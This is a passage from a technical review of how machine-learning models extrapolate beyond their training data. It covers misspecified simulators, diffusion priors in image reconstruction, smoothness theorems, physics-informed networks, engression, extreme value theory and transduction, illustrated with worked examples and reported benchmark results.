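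Non-uniqueness makes the spread even harder to interpret. For points spread evenly around a circle, the total variance equals the square of the radius, so a perfect posterior has a variance of 4 for $z = 4$ and 25 for $z = 25$. A threshold of 5 would accept the first and always reject the second, even after the loop had found the right circle. The spread is also small when a solution is missing. For $y = 2.25$, the variance should be about 2.25 if both solutions are equally likely, but the network trained with only the solution 1.5 gives about 0.001.

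Measuring disagreement between models avoids the problem with the circle, because models that all return the same circle agree, whatever its size. But it does not reveal missing solutions. Four networks trained between $-1$ and 2 would all return 1.5 for $y = 2.25$, so the loop would never start. The circle experiment could not expose this weakness because its training region was a disc centred on the origin, which contained either the whole circle of solutions or none of it for every $z$.

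Since the loop already needs a simulator, the user could also run the proposed causes through it. For a proposed cause of 3.25, the simulator gives 10.56 instead of 9, which shows that the solution is false more directly than any measure of spread. To find a missing solution, the user has to simulate causes that no model has proposed, such as a few values of $x$ below $-1$.

### When the simulator is wrong

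In the cases so far, the forward model was correct and only the range of causes was too narrow. Scientists who train on simulations often face an incorrect forward model as well. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) lists three ways real data can conflict with simulated data: the simulator may leave out part of the real mechanism, the prior may give little probability to the true cause, or the measurement may be unlike anything simulated. In such cases, learned posteriors can be overconfident or biased. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) attributes this to extrapolation, as in the failures above, because the network must make inferences from data the simulator cannot produce.

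Cosmologists have seen this with real data. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) describes networks that scored about equally well on held-out simulations but gave widely differing posteriors for the observed galaxies. The researchers treat this disagreement as a sign that the simulations do not match the observations. Another sign was that the estimates were biased on simulations made with a different forward model.

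Measurements can look familiar even when the simulator is wrong, and then neither sign has to appear. Suppose the instrument outputs $x^2 + 1$ but the simulations assume $x^2$. If the true $x$ is 0.5, the reading is 1.25. Every network trained between $-1$ and 2 then returns about 1.12, and running the simulator on that value reproduces the reading. Detecting the error requires a case where the true $x$ is known.

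*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) proposes fitting a model of the gap between simulations and reality, using real observations whose causes are unknown. This can help if the gap has the assumed form. But in the example above, unlabelled readings cannot distinguish an offset of 1 from a population with larger values of $x$ unless the prior rules one out.

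### Faces on a cat

In image reconstruction, a scan or blurred photo contains too little information to determine every pixel, so a diffusion model trained on similar images serves as the prior and fills in the rest. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes artefacts that look wrong from plausible details that the measurements do not support. The unsupported details are more dangerous because a doctor looking at a scan has no visual reason to doubt them.

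*FB-GDM* (2026) used a model trained only on faces to restore 30 blurred photographs of other subjects. One standard method put facial features on a cat and turned the roof of a cabin into face-like patterns. The paper's proposed method remained robust with the same model and photographs. A prior from the wrong domain therefore need not ruin a reconstruction, and much depends on how the method balances the prior against the measurement.

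*Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026) offers more evidence that mismatched priors can work. It cites a 2021 result in which a model trained only on brain scans successfully reconstructed scans of knees and abdomens. When measurements are informative, they fix the main structure of the image, and the prior contributes mostly local regularities that brain and knee scans share, such as neighbouring pixels being similar. The choice of prior matters much more when measurements carry little information. Likewise, for $y = x^2$, if a second instrument measures the sign of $x$, even a lopsided prior does little harm, provided it gives both signs some probability.

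There are also ways to detect when a prior does not fit. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) reconstructs an image several times from random subsets of its measurements. In a test on handwritten digits, where only the digit 0 was familiar, the reconstructions varied more for the other digits. This makes sense because the prior and the data conflict when an image is unfamiliar, so the result depends on which measurements remain. But the method would miss a detail that the prior adds to every reconstruction.

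*KLIP* (Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) instead measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, and can do so separately for each patch of the image. With a prior trained on healthy livers, the method detected scans with tumours. It needs no examples of tumours, but it does need measurements informative enough to move the posterior. If the measurements contain no information about a patch, the posterior there stays at the prior, so a tumour would look normal.

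### Low errors on out-of-distribution targets

One study appears to contradict most of this section. Bao and Zang (2025), in *A unified physics-informed generative operator framework for general inverse problems*, report accurate solutions well outside the training distribution. In their first problem, the unknown is how easily fluid flows through each point of a square, and the data are pressures at 100 sensors. Their method compresses each training field into a short list of numbers, then searches over such lists for one that reproduces the pressures. The training fields had the form

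$$k(x_1, x_2) = 2.1 + \sin(\omega_1 x_1) + \cos(\omega_2 x_2)$$

with both frequencies between 0 and $7\pi/4$. For the out-of-distribution test, both were between $7\pi/4$ and $2\pi$. In the second problem, the unknown is the electrical conductivity inside a square, and the data are the currents that 20 patterns of voltage produce at its edge. The table gives the relative errors at the lowest and highest noise levels.

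| Problem | Target | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow | In distribution | 0.56% | 1.15% |
| Fluid flow | Out of distribution | 0.64% | 1.94% |
| Conductivity | In distribution | 0.44% | 2.77% |
| Conductivity | Out of distribution | 2.19% | 2.93% |

The result is partly explained by how close the flow test stayed to the training data. The new frequencies extend the training range by only a seventh of its width, and the new fields are still sums of one sine and one cosine. The networks' activation function also contains a sine, which may have suited these targets, much as a squaring activation suited quadratic functions.

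The measurements are also unusually informative. In the flow problem, 100 pressures constrain a field that depends on only two numbers. The conductivity problem has 128 sensors for each of the 20 voltage patterns, or 2,560 readings. A second solution is unlikely to fit so much data, so these tests involve extrapolation with hardly any non-uniqueness. The same was true of the brain model that could reconstruct knees.

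Bao and Zang give some of the credit to physics. Their search penalises any candidate whose predicted pressures violate the flow equation, which holds outside the training range as well as inside it. A false solution like $-1.625$ would have to satisfy the equation as well as match the data, which is much harder. This explanation is convincing for the flow problem but less so for the conductivity problem, where the researchers reduced the weight of the equation from 1 to 0.001 for the out-of-distribution target. The equation had also shaped the network during training, so it may still have helped, but it had much less influence on the search. Changing the weight is also a practical problem, because a user with a real measurement would not know that the target was out of distribution and so would not know which weight to choose.

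The method returns a single field for each set of measurements, so it could not have revealed any second solution. The researchers expect it to do worse on fields extremely far from the training data. A harder test would repeat the flow problem with five sensors instead of 100, and with frequencies twice as high as any in training.

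## Assumptions that make extrapolation possible

When new simulations or measurements can't extend the training range, any prediction outside it depends on an assumption about how the function continues. These assumptions range from weak ones, such as a limit on how fast the function changes, to complete physical laws. Each rules out some of the functions that fit the training data, and each leads to a different kind of error when it is false.

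### Limits on slope and curvature

The usual guarantee assumes only that slopes are limited. Suppose the true function $f$ never changes by more than $L_f$ per unit of distance, and the model $\hat f$ never by more than $L_{\hat f}$. Their difference then changes by at most $L_f + L_{\hat f}$ per unit. If we move each training input to the position of a test input, the average error can grow by at most this rate times the average distance moved:

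$$\mathbb{E}_{test}|f - \hat f| \le \mathbb{E}_{train}|f - \hat f| + (L_f + L_{\hat f})\, W$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

Suppose a model of $x^2$ is exact between $-3$ and 3 and follows the tangents beyond. Its slope is at most 6, and the true slope is at most 8 up to $x = 4$. At $x = 4$, one unit from the data, the bound therefore allows an error of $6 + 8 = 14$, but the actual error is 1. More training data can't improve the bound, because they reduce only its first term, which is already zero. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) point out in *Into the Danger Zone* that such bounds mean little for large shifts. The bounds become especially loose with many inputs. If the range of each of $d$ inputs grows from 1 to $1 + \delta$, the distance from the old range to the farthest new point grows in proportion to $\delta\sqrt{d}$.

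Limits on curvature are more informative. Engelke and colleagues describe a method by Pfister and Bühlmann, which assumes that derivatives of a chosen order stay within the same limits outside the training range as inside it. For $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the second derivative lies between $-1$ and $1$. At a distance $t$ past $\pi$, the function must therefore lie within $t^2/2$ of the tangent, whose value is $-t$. At $t = 1$, this gives bounds of $-1.5$ and $-0.5$, and the true value is $-0.84$. At $x = 2\pi$, the bounds are $-8.1$ and $1.8$, which contain the true value of $0$ but are too wide to be of much use. If the true function bends more sharply outside the training range than inside it, it can fall outside these bounds, and we could not detect this from the training data.

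### A theorem for very smooth functions of many inputs

Adcock and colleagues prove that, under a stronger assumption, more data from inside the training range can push the error outside it towards zero. In their setting, the training inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1 in every coordinate, and the test inputs may lie anywhere between $-\omega$ and $\omega$. The true function must be holomorphic, meaning that it extends to complex numbers and equals a convergent power series around every point. Two holomorphic functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so the assumption excludes every member of the family $g_c$ except $x^2$.

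The theorem also needs a measure of how far the function extends smoothly. Each input $i$ gets a number $b_i \ge 0$, and the function as a whole gets a budget $\varepsilon$. The function must continue past $\pm 1$ by a distance $e_i$ in each input, without exceeding 1 in size, whenever

$$\sum_i b_i e_i \le \varepsilon$$

(The continuation covers an ellipse in the complex plane that reaches $1 + e_i$ on the real line.) If $b_i$ is small, the function continues smoothly a long way in that input.

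Now let $\zeta(\omega) = \omega + \sqrt{\omega^2 - 1}$, write $\lVert b \rVert_1$ for the sum of the $b_i$, and choose a number $p$ between 0 and 1. The main condition is

$$\left(\zeta(\omega)^{2/p - 1} - 1\right) \lVert b \rVert_1 < \varepsilon$$

The $b_i$ must also shrink fast enough from one input to the next, and they must shrink faster when $p$ is smaller. If both conditions hold, then with high probability the largest error in the enlarged region is at most a constant times $(m/\log^4 m)^{1 - 1/p}$, where $m$ is the number of noise-free examples.

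For example, let $\omega = 1.25$, so the test range is a quarter wider than the training range. Then $\zeta = 1.25 + 0.75 = 2$. With $p = 1/2$, the exponent $2/p - 1$ is 3, so the condition becomes $7\lVert b \rVert_1 < \varepsilon$, and the error falls roughly as $1/m$. By the definition of the budget, this condition means that the function continues smoothly for 7 units past the training range in all inputs at once. Guaranteeing this rate at 1.25 therefore requires the function to be smooth up to 8. A slower rate, roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$, requires only $3\lVert b \rVert_1 < \varepsilon$, with $p = 2/3$. These approximate rates omit a large logarithmic factor. For $p = 1/2$, going from a million to a billion examples lowers the bound by a factor of about 200, compared with 1,000 if it fell exactly as $1/m$.

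With a single input, extrapolation by the same factor is much less stable. A polynomial of degree 10 that stays between $-1$ and 1 inside the training range can reach 512 at 1.25, so a fitting error of 0.01 inside the range could become an error of about 5 outside it. Each extra degree roughly doubles this amplification. Stable extrapolation therefore requires a low degree, which gives up the very fast convergence that polynomials otherwise achieve for smooth functions of one input.

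With many inputs, convergence is slower even inside the training range, so extrapolating beyond that range slows it less. Adcock and colleagues show that one can choose $k$ polynomial terms so that a root-mean-square difference between two candidates inside the range grows by a factor of at most $\sqrt{k}$ outside, which stops candidates that agree on the data from diverging arbitrarily. With 100 terms, a difference of 0.01 inside becomes at most 0.1 anywhere in the enlarged region. When every input's range grows by the same factor, the error outside falls at the same rate as the error inside, which they call a "blessing of high dimensionality".

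The test range can grow without limit from one input to the next if the $b_i$ shrink quickly enough. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because a function that stays below 1 in size over an enormous range of one input can hardly vary with that input over a much smaller range. The test points are therefore far from the data mainly in directions that barely affect the output.

The guarantee has several practical limits. If each measurement can be off by up to $\chi$, the tightest error bound the theorem can give for $p = 1/2$ is a constant times $\chi^{2/3}$, so when $\chi$ is 0.001, the bound is about 0.01 times that constant. The fitting method must compare an impractical number of polynomial models, and both it and the neural-network version require knowing the size of the test region. Many useful functions are also not holomorphic. For example, a metal's stress-strain curve can bend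 abruptly where the metal starts to yield, and the theorem gives no guarantee if that point lies just past the training range.

### Experiments beyond the theorem

In their experiments, Adcock and colleagues used more practical methods that were not given the test region. They fitted polynomials to a function of 32 inputs. For this function, their formula predicts an error that falls only as $m^{-0.08}$ at 1.25 and no convergence from 1.343 onwards. The actual error fell faster than predicted, and kept falling at 1.6 and 1.8. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient for this function but far from necessary.

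Ordinary tanh networks gave similar results on standard engineering formulas. For a seven-input model of a piston, the error fell as $m^{-0.44}$ inside the training range and as $m^{-0.21}$ when the test range was 1.4 times as wide. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts the error by 64% inside the training range and by 38% over the wider range.

The team also tested neural operators, which are networks whose inputs and outputs are whole functions. One predicted a fluid's pressure from a map of how easily the fluid flows through each point of a square. The team trained it on smooth random maps and tested it on rougher maps and on maps made of uniform patches with sharp edges. Another predicted the later motion of a swirling fluid from its initial state, and the team tested it on rougher initial states than those in its training set. In both problems, the error on the new inputs kept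 falling as the training set grew. It fell more slowly for rougher inputs, and the decline was slow for the maps with sharp edges. In the swirling-fluid problem, the errors were also far smaller than the Wasserstein distance in the usual bound.

These results contrast with the earlier tests on hydrogen compounds, where more data without hydrogen made predictions worse. One difference is that a smooth random map already contains ripples of every size, and a rougher map contains the same ripples with stronger fine ones, whereas none of the training compounds in the hydrogen tests contained hydrogen. The operator experiments also go beyond the theorem, which covers only specially constructed networks and bounded training inputs. They are therefore evidence about two fluid problems, not about neural operators in general.

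### Coordinates

A change of coordinates can turn a curve into a straight line, which is easy to continue. Taking logarithms of both $x$ and $y$ turns the power law $y = x^2$ into $\log y = 2\log x$. Taking the logarithm of $y$ alone turns the exponential $y = 4^{x-1}$ into $\log y = (x - 1)\log 4$. Aguilar and colleagues found these two functions hard to tell apart between 1 and 2. They fitted a straight line in each set of coordinates to noisy data from each function, then extrapolated from 2 to 10.

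| Coordinates of the straight line | Error if the power law is true | Error if the exponential is true |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithms of $x$ and $y$ | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| Logarithm of $y$ only | over 9,999% | 12.8% |

Choosing the coordinates means choosing between the two laws. Even with the correct coordinates for the exponential, small errors in the fitted line grow quickly. If the line is right at $x = 1.5$ but its slope is 1% too steep, the prediction at $x = 10$ is about 12% too high.

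Good coordinates help only if the model can also extend a straight line beyond the training data. After taking logarithms, the training inputs run from 0 to 0.69 and the test inputs from 0.69 to 2.30, so the model still has to extrapolate. On the power law, a neural network had an error of 83.3% with the correct logarithmic coordinates, hardly better than 85.1% with raw values.

Aguilar and colleagues then ran four tests with examples from the natural sciences. The last two rows of the table give the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

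| Test | Structure supplied | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction rates at new concentrations | Products of concentrations, linear regression | 24.4% error | 0.0% error |
| Orbital periods of planets farther from their stars | Logarithms of distance and stellar mass, linear regression | 79.0% error | 3.8% error |
| Protein-coding DNA in five new organisms | Three-letter code, stop signals, amino acid frequencies | 0.46–0.82 | 0.75–0.96 |
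| Tumours in tissue images from a new hospital | Correction for the colour of the stain | 0.754 | 0.984 |

The tests are not equally strong evidence. The researchers simulated the reaction data from the same terms they gave the regression, so a perfect result is unsurprising. The planet test used 1,881 real planets near their stars to predict 481 farther out, and the fitted exponents, 1.493 and $-0.493$, nearly match the 1.5 and $-0.5$ of Kepler's third law. But astronomers often use that law to calculate a planet's distance from its period, so the regression may partly have recovered a formula used to compile the catalogue.

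In the DNA test, the biological features also raised the score on the training species, yeast, from 0.745 to 0.962, so their benefit was not limited to extrapolation. The tissue test suggests that the exact physical law can matter less than removing the right source of variation. The stain correction is based on a law of light absorption, but simply standardising each image's colours, which uses no physics, scored 0.987. Randomly changing the colours lowered the score to 0.631.

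Supplying only part of the structure can increase error. In a test with four interacting periodic inputs, giving the network the sine and cosine of only some of them led to errors between 0.503 and 0.599, compared with 0.353 for raw inputs. Even with the full set of correct coordinates, the network needed enough data to fill the new space, about $4^d$ examples for $d$ periodic inputs, which is 256 for four inputs and about 65,000 for eight.

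### Physical equations

A physics-informed network uses a known equation as a second source of training signal. For example, the sine satisfies $y'' = -y$, so one can train a network $f$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \big(f''(z_j) + f(z_j)\big)^2$$

The first term measures the misfit to the data. The second measures how badly the network violates the equation at $q$ check points $z_j$, which may lie outside the training range because they need no measurements. The equation has only one solution with a given value and slope at a given point, so a network that fits the data and satisfies the equation all the way to $3\pi$ must follow the sine that far, but neither term constrains it beyond the last check point.

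Training can still fail when the equation is correct. The constant function $y = 0$ satisfies $y'' = -y$, as the sine does, so a network can follow the sine through the data and then flatten to zero. It violates the equation only in a short transition, which may fall between the points where the equation is checked if they are widely spaced.

If the equation is wrong, the network's extrapolation will be wrong too. The equation $y'' = -y$ describes a pendulum only for small swings. A pendulum that swings 57 degrees to each side takes about 7% longer per swing than the equation predicts. This difference is hard to notice in a short, noisy record, but after about eight swings the network would place the pendulum on the wrong side. Aguilar and colleagues also write that physics-informed networks help when the assumed structure matches the true process and do worse when it doesn't.

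A weaker physical assumption fixes only some aspects of the prediction. A Hamiltonian neural network, for instance, has conservation of energy built in but learns the energy function from data. Rocha and colleagues note that such a network can predict the wrong path while keeping its energy constant.

Discovering an equation from data requires fewer assumptions than starting with a known one. In sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), the user lists possible terms, such as $u$, $u^3$ and various derivatives, and uses regression to look for a few that explain the data. Rowan tried this on simulations of two substances that diffuse and separate. Given nine possible terms, including all the true ones, the method recovered the equation, which then predicted accurately outside the training range.

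Rowan also replaced the list with a neural network that could represent almost any differential equation. This version fitted the training data but soon became inaccurate beyond it. A neural operator, which contains no equation, also failed, though less badly. To extrapolate, the method therefore needed the right terms as well as the general form of a differential equation.

If a list of candidate terms lacks the right ones, the search can fail without any obvious sign. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from their formula search, one formula still stood out clearly as the best. Aguilar and colleagues propose comparing candidate coordinates by how badly a sparse equation fits outside the training range. In their tests with suitable dynamics, the misfit was at most 0.012 for correct coordinates and between about 0.04 and 670,000 for wrong ones. For a process based on the tanh function,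 no candidate in their lists could match exactly, and the candidates could not be ranked by misfit.

### Networks that follow an algorithm

The structure can also come from an algorithm. Xu, Zhang and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks continue in straight lines, used this to explain why some graph networks work on larger graphs than those in training. Consider the shortest route from a starting town to every other town on a road map. A standard algorithm repeatedly updates the distance $d(u)$ to each town $u$ from the distances to its neighbours $v$:

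$$d(u) \leftarrow \min_v \big(d(v) + w(v,u)\big)$$

where $w(v,u)$ is the length of the road between them. A graph network also updates each point from its neighbours. If its designer has it take the minimum over neighbours, the learned part needs only to add two numbers, which is linear, and a ReLU network can extrapolate that. If the network adds up its neighbours' contributions instead, the learned part has to imitate the minimum, which is not linear, and it fails on larger graphs.

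Molecular weight is a sum over atoms, so taking the minimum would be wrong. The designer has to know which operation to use, but not the whole answer.

### Noise that reveals the function

Some methods make assumptions about randomness instead of about the shape of the function. The usual statistical model is $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, with noise added to the output. Engression, which Shen and Meinshausen developed, assumes instead that the noise acts on the input, before the function:

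$$Y = f(X + \varepsilon)$$

An input at the edge of the training range then sometimes produces an output that belongs to a point beyond the edge.

Suppose $f(x) = x^2$, the training inputs lie between 2 and 3, and normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.5 is added to the input before $f$ is applied. At $x = 3$ the median output is 9. At $x = 2$ an output of 9 is at the 97.7th percentile, because it requires noise of 1, or two standard deviations. Comparing the two shows how often the noise raises the input by at least one unit. The 97.7th percentile of the outputs at $x = 3$, which is 16, must therefore be $f(4)$. The argument requires $f$ to be always rising or always falling, since otherwise an output could come from more than one point.

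How far this works depends on how much noise there is. Among 1,000 measurements near the edge, the largest noise value is typically a little over three standard deviations, so here the data carry information up to about $x = 4.6$. The method also requires the noise to enter before the squaring. If the instrument adds it afterward, the highest readings at $x = 3$ give no information about $f(4)$. The data allow a partial check of this assumption, because noise on the input spreads the outputs more widely where the function is steeper.

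In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) find that ordinary engression struggles with combinations of inputs, and they extend the idea to handle them. In drug research, for example, the training data might contain responses to single drugs while the user wants predictions for pairs. Their model adds a separate effect for each input to an interaction term, which is a function of the inputs' weighted sum plus noise. If two drugs each have a weight of 1 and doses up to 1, single-drug data cover sums up to 1, but predicting the response to both at full dose requires the interaction term at a sum of 2. Adding noise to the sum gives the model some training values above 1.

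Šola and colleagues prove that single-drug data can identify this model, and they report success on simulated and real data. The proof again requires the output to rise or fall steadily with the noise, and their neural-network implementation does not enforce all the assumptions. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell from single-drug data alone whether a user has chosen a suitable number of interaction terms.

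### Extreme values

Extreme value theory assumes that the far tail of a distribution continues the pattern of its moderately extreme values. For most familiar distributions, the values of $X$ above a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(X > x \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{x - u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

One estimates the scale $\sigma$ and the shape $\gamma$ from the observations above the threshold, then solves for the level that $X$ exceeds with a chosen small probability. A positive $\gamma$ means a heavy tail, a zero $\gamma$ means an exponential tail, and a negative $\gamma$ means the distribution has an upper limit.

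Say a river's flow exceeds 10 units on 5% of days, and $\sigma$ is 2. The table gives the flow that the formula predicts for rarer events.

| Shape $\gamma$ | Exceeded on one day in 1,000 | Exceeded on one day in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $-0.2$ | 15.4 | 18.2 |
| 0 | 17.8 | 27.0 |
| 0.2 | 21.9 | 54.9 |

A modest change in $\gamma$ barely affects the estimate near the data but triples it further out. $\gamma$ is hard to estimate well because the calculation uses only the few observations above the threshold. Lowering the threshold adds observations, but the added ones may not follow the limiting pattern.

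Engelke and colleagues review ways to combine this theory with machine learning. For example, a neural network or random forest can estimate the threshold, $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ separately for each set of weather conditions. For extreme inputs, one method converts the input and output to a common scale, on which the median output is in many cases close to a linear function of the input. This method limits the error up to a distance that depends on the sample size.

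These methods extrapolate from rare events to rarer ones within one distribution. They help little when a new mechanism produces the extreme event. If the largest floods on record came from rain and the next one comes from a broken dam, the tail of the earlier distribution does not predict its size.

### Predicting from differences

Transduction predicts a new case from a known example, called an anchor, and the difference between the two. The square function shows how this can help. Write the new input as $a + d$, where $a$ is the anchor and $d$ the difference:

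$$(a + d)^2 = a^2 \cdot 1 + 2a \cdot d + 1 \cdot d^2$$

If the training range is $-3$ to 3, then 4 is a new input, but both the anchor 3 and the difference 1 are familiar. The right-hand side is a sum of three products, each with one factor that depends on $a$ and one that depends on $d$. A model with this form can learn the factors from familiar pairs and combine them correctly for the new pair. Transduction turns a new value into a new combination of familiar ones. It assumes that a sum of a few such products describes the function, both within the training range and outside it.

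In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to materials and molecules, using a network to learn the factors. They removed the 5% of cases with the highest values of a property and trained on most of the rest. For each test material, the program looks for an anchor that differs from it in much the same way as two training materials differ from each other. To predict the stiffness of a compound of boron, rhenium and uranium, it used a compound of bismuth, holmium and palladium as the anchor. The training data contained a similar pair of compounds, with thorium in place of uranium and dysprosium in place of holmium.

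For each score, the table compares the method with whichever of three other methods did best. Precision is the share of a model's top candidates that really were among the best, estimated for a realistic mix of ordinary and extreme cases.

| Property | Error, best other method | Error, transduction | Precision, best other method | Precision, transduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus, Materials Project (GPa) | 57.8 | 45.8 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
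| Yield strength of steel (MPa) | 731 | 591 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Thermal conductivity (logarithm) | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Thermal expansion (logarithm) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Elastic anisotropy | 60.0 | 59.8 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Energy of dissolving a molecule in water | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Transduction had the lowest average error on ten of the twelve properties of solids and all four properties of molecules. Some margins, such as the one for elastic anisotropy, are smaller than the statistical uncertainty. The steel data contain only 312 samples, so the extreme group has about 16. The gains in precision on bulk modulus and solvation energy are more convincing, and would save a laboratory many wasted experiments.

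The test involves new outputs, but not necessarily new kinds of material. The method assumes that similar changes in composition cause similar changes in a property. This is reasonable within a family of compounds, but it could fail when the bonding changes, as with graphite in the earlier battery tests.

### Whether only an exact model can extrapolate

Rocha and colleagues regard most of these remedies as special cases of one principle. They argue that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if its calculation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Rowan sets a similar condition for physical models. Rowan says it is unclear how to prove the condition, but argues that a model of the wrong form would need extraordinary luck to be right outside its training data.

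The cases where extrapolation succeeds support these assumptions. As described earlier, ReLU networks can extrapolate functions made of straight pieces, such as $|x|$, but not curves. This difference is explained by the fact that ReLU networks are also made of straight pieces, not by more data or larger networks. The training data must also include every corner of the function. A network could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it were trained on only three of them, it would not produce the other forty-seven.

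Exactness matters even more when a model applies the same step repeatedly. If each step adds an error of 0.0001 and every later step doubles it, the total error after 20 steps is about 100. Exact steps avoid this because they add no error. Rocha and colleagues point to a system called differentiable inductive logic programming, which searches for a rule by gradient descent. It then discards the network and runs the rule. Trained on the integers from 0 to 6, it produced a program that works on integers of any size.

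The theorem of Adcock and colleagues shows that the principle is too strong if "generalizes" means "predicts accurately". Their fitted polynomials need not have the form of the true function, yet with enough clean data the error in the enlarged region can become as small as one likes. Rocha and colleagues could answer that their criterion concerns exactness, not accuracy, but then the principle is close to a definition, since only an exact model can be exactly right. An engineer who needs a prediction within 1% at 1.25 times the training range doesn't need an exact model. The case for the principle is much stronger at unlimited distances, as with Rowan's condition.

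They also claim that people supply the structure in nearly all the successful methods. In the examples above, someone chose the logarithms, the physical equation, the list of possible terms or the minimum over neighbours. Even to use the smoothness theorem, someone has to assume that the function is holomorphic, although this requires knowing much less than the function's formula.

Learning the structure from data is possible in principle but can be hard. Aguilar and colleagues trained three kinds of sequence network to predict labels that repeated at a fixed interval. When the researchers supplied the sine and cosine for the correct interval, the average error at later positions was at most 0.22%. When the networks had to learn the frequencies, gradient descent did not reliably find the correct one, although the networks could represent it.

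Broad training data are another source of structure. TimesFM is a forecasting model trained on a large collection of time series. Given only the raw values of a sine wave, with no further training and no indication that the series was periodic, it continued the curve with an error of 8.9%, compared with 155.9% for a network trained on that sine wave alone. This suggests that a person need not supply the structure for each problem, though the forecast was still far from exact.

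TimesFM's learned preference was still an assumption that could be false. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values from the ninth-degree polynomial that imitates the sine, it continued them as a sine again, with an error of 99.8%. The forecast was reasonable, because most series that look like one period of a wave probably do repeat. But a user with an unusual series would have had no warning, because the preference came from other people's data.
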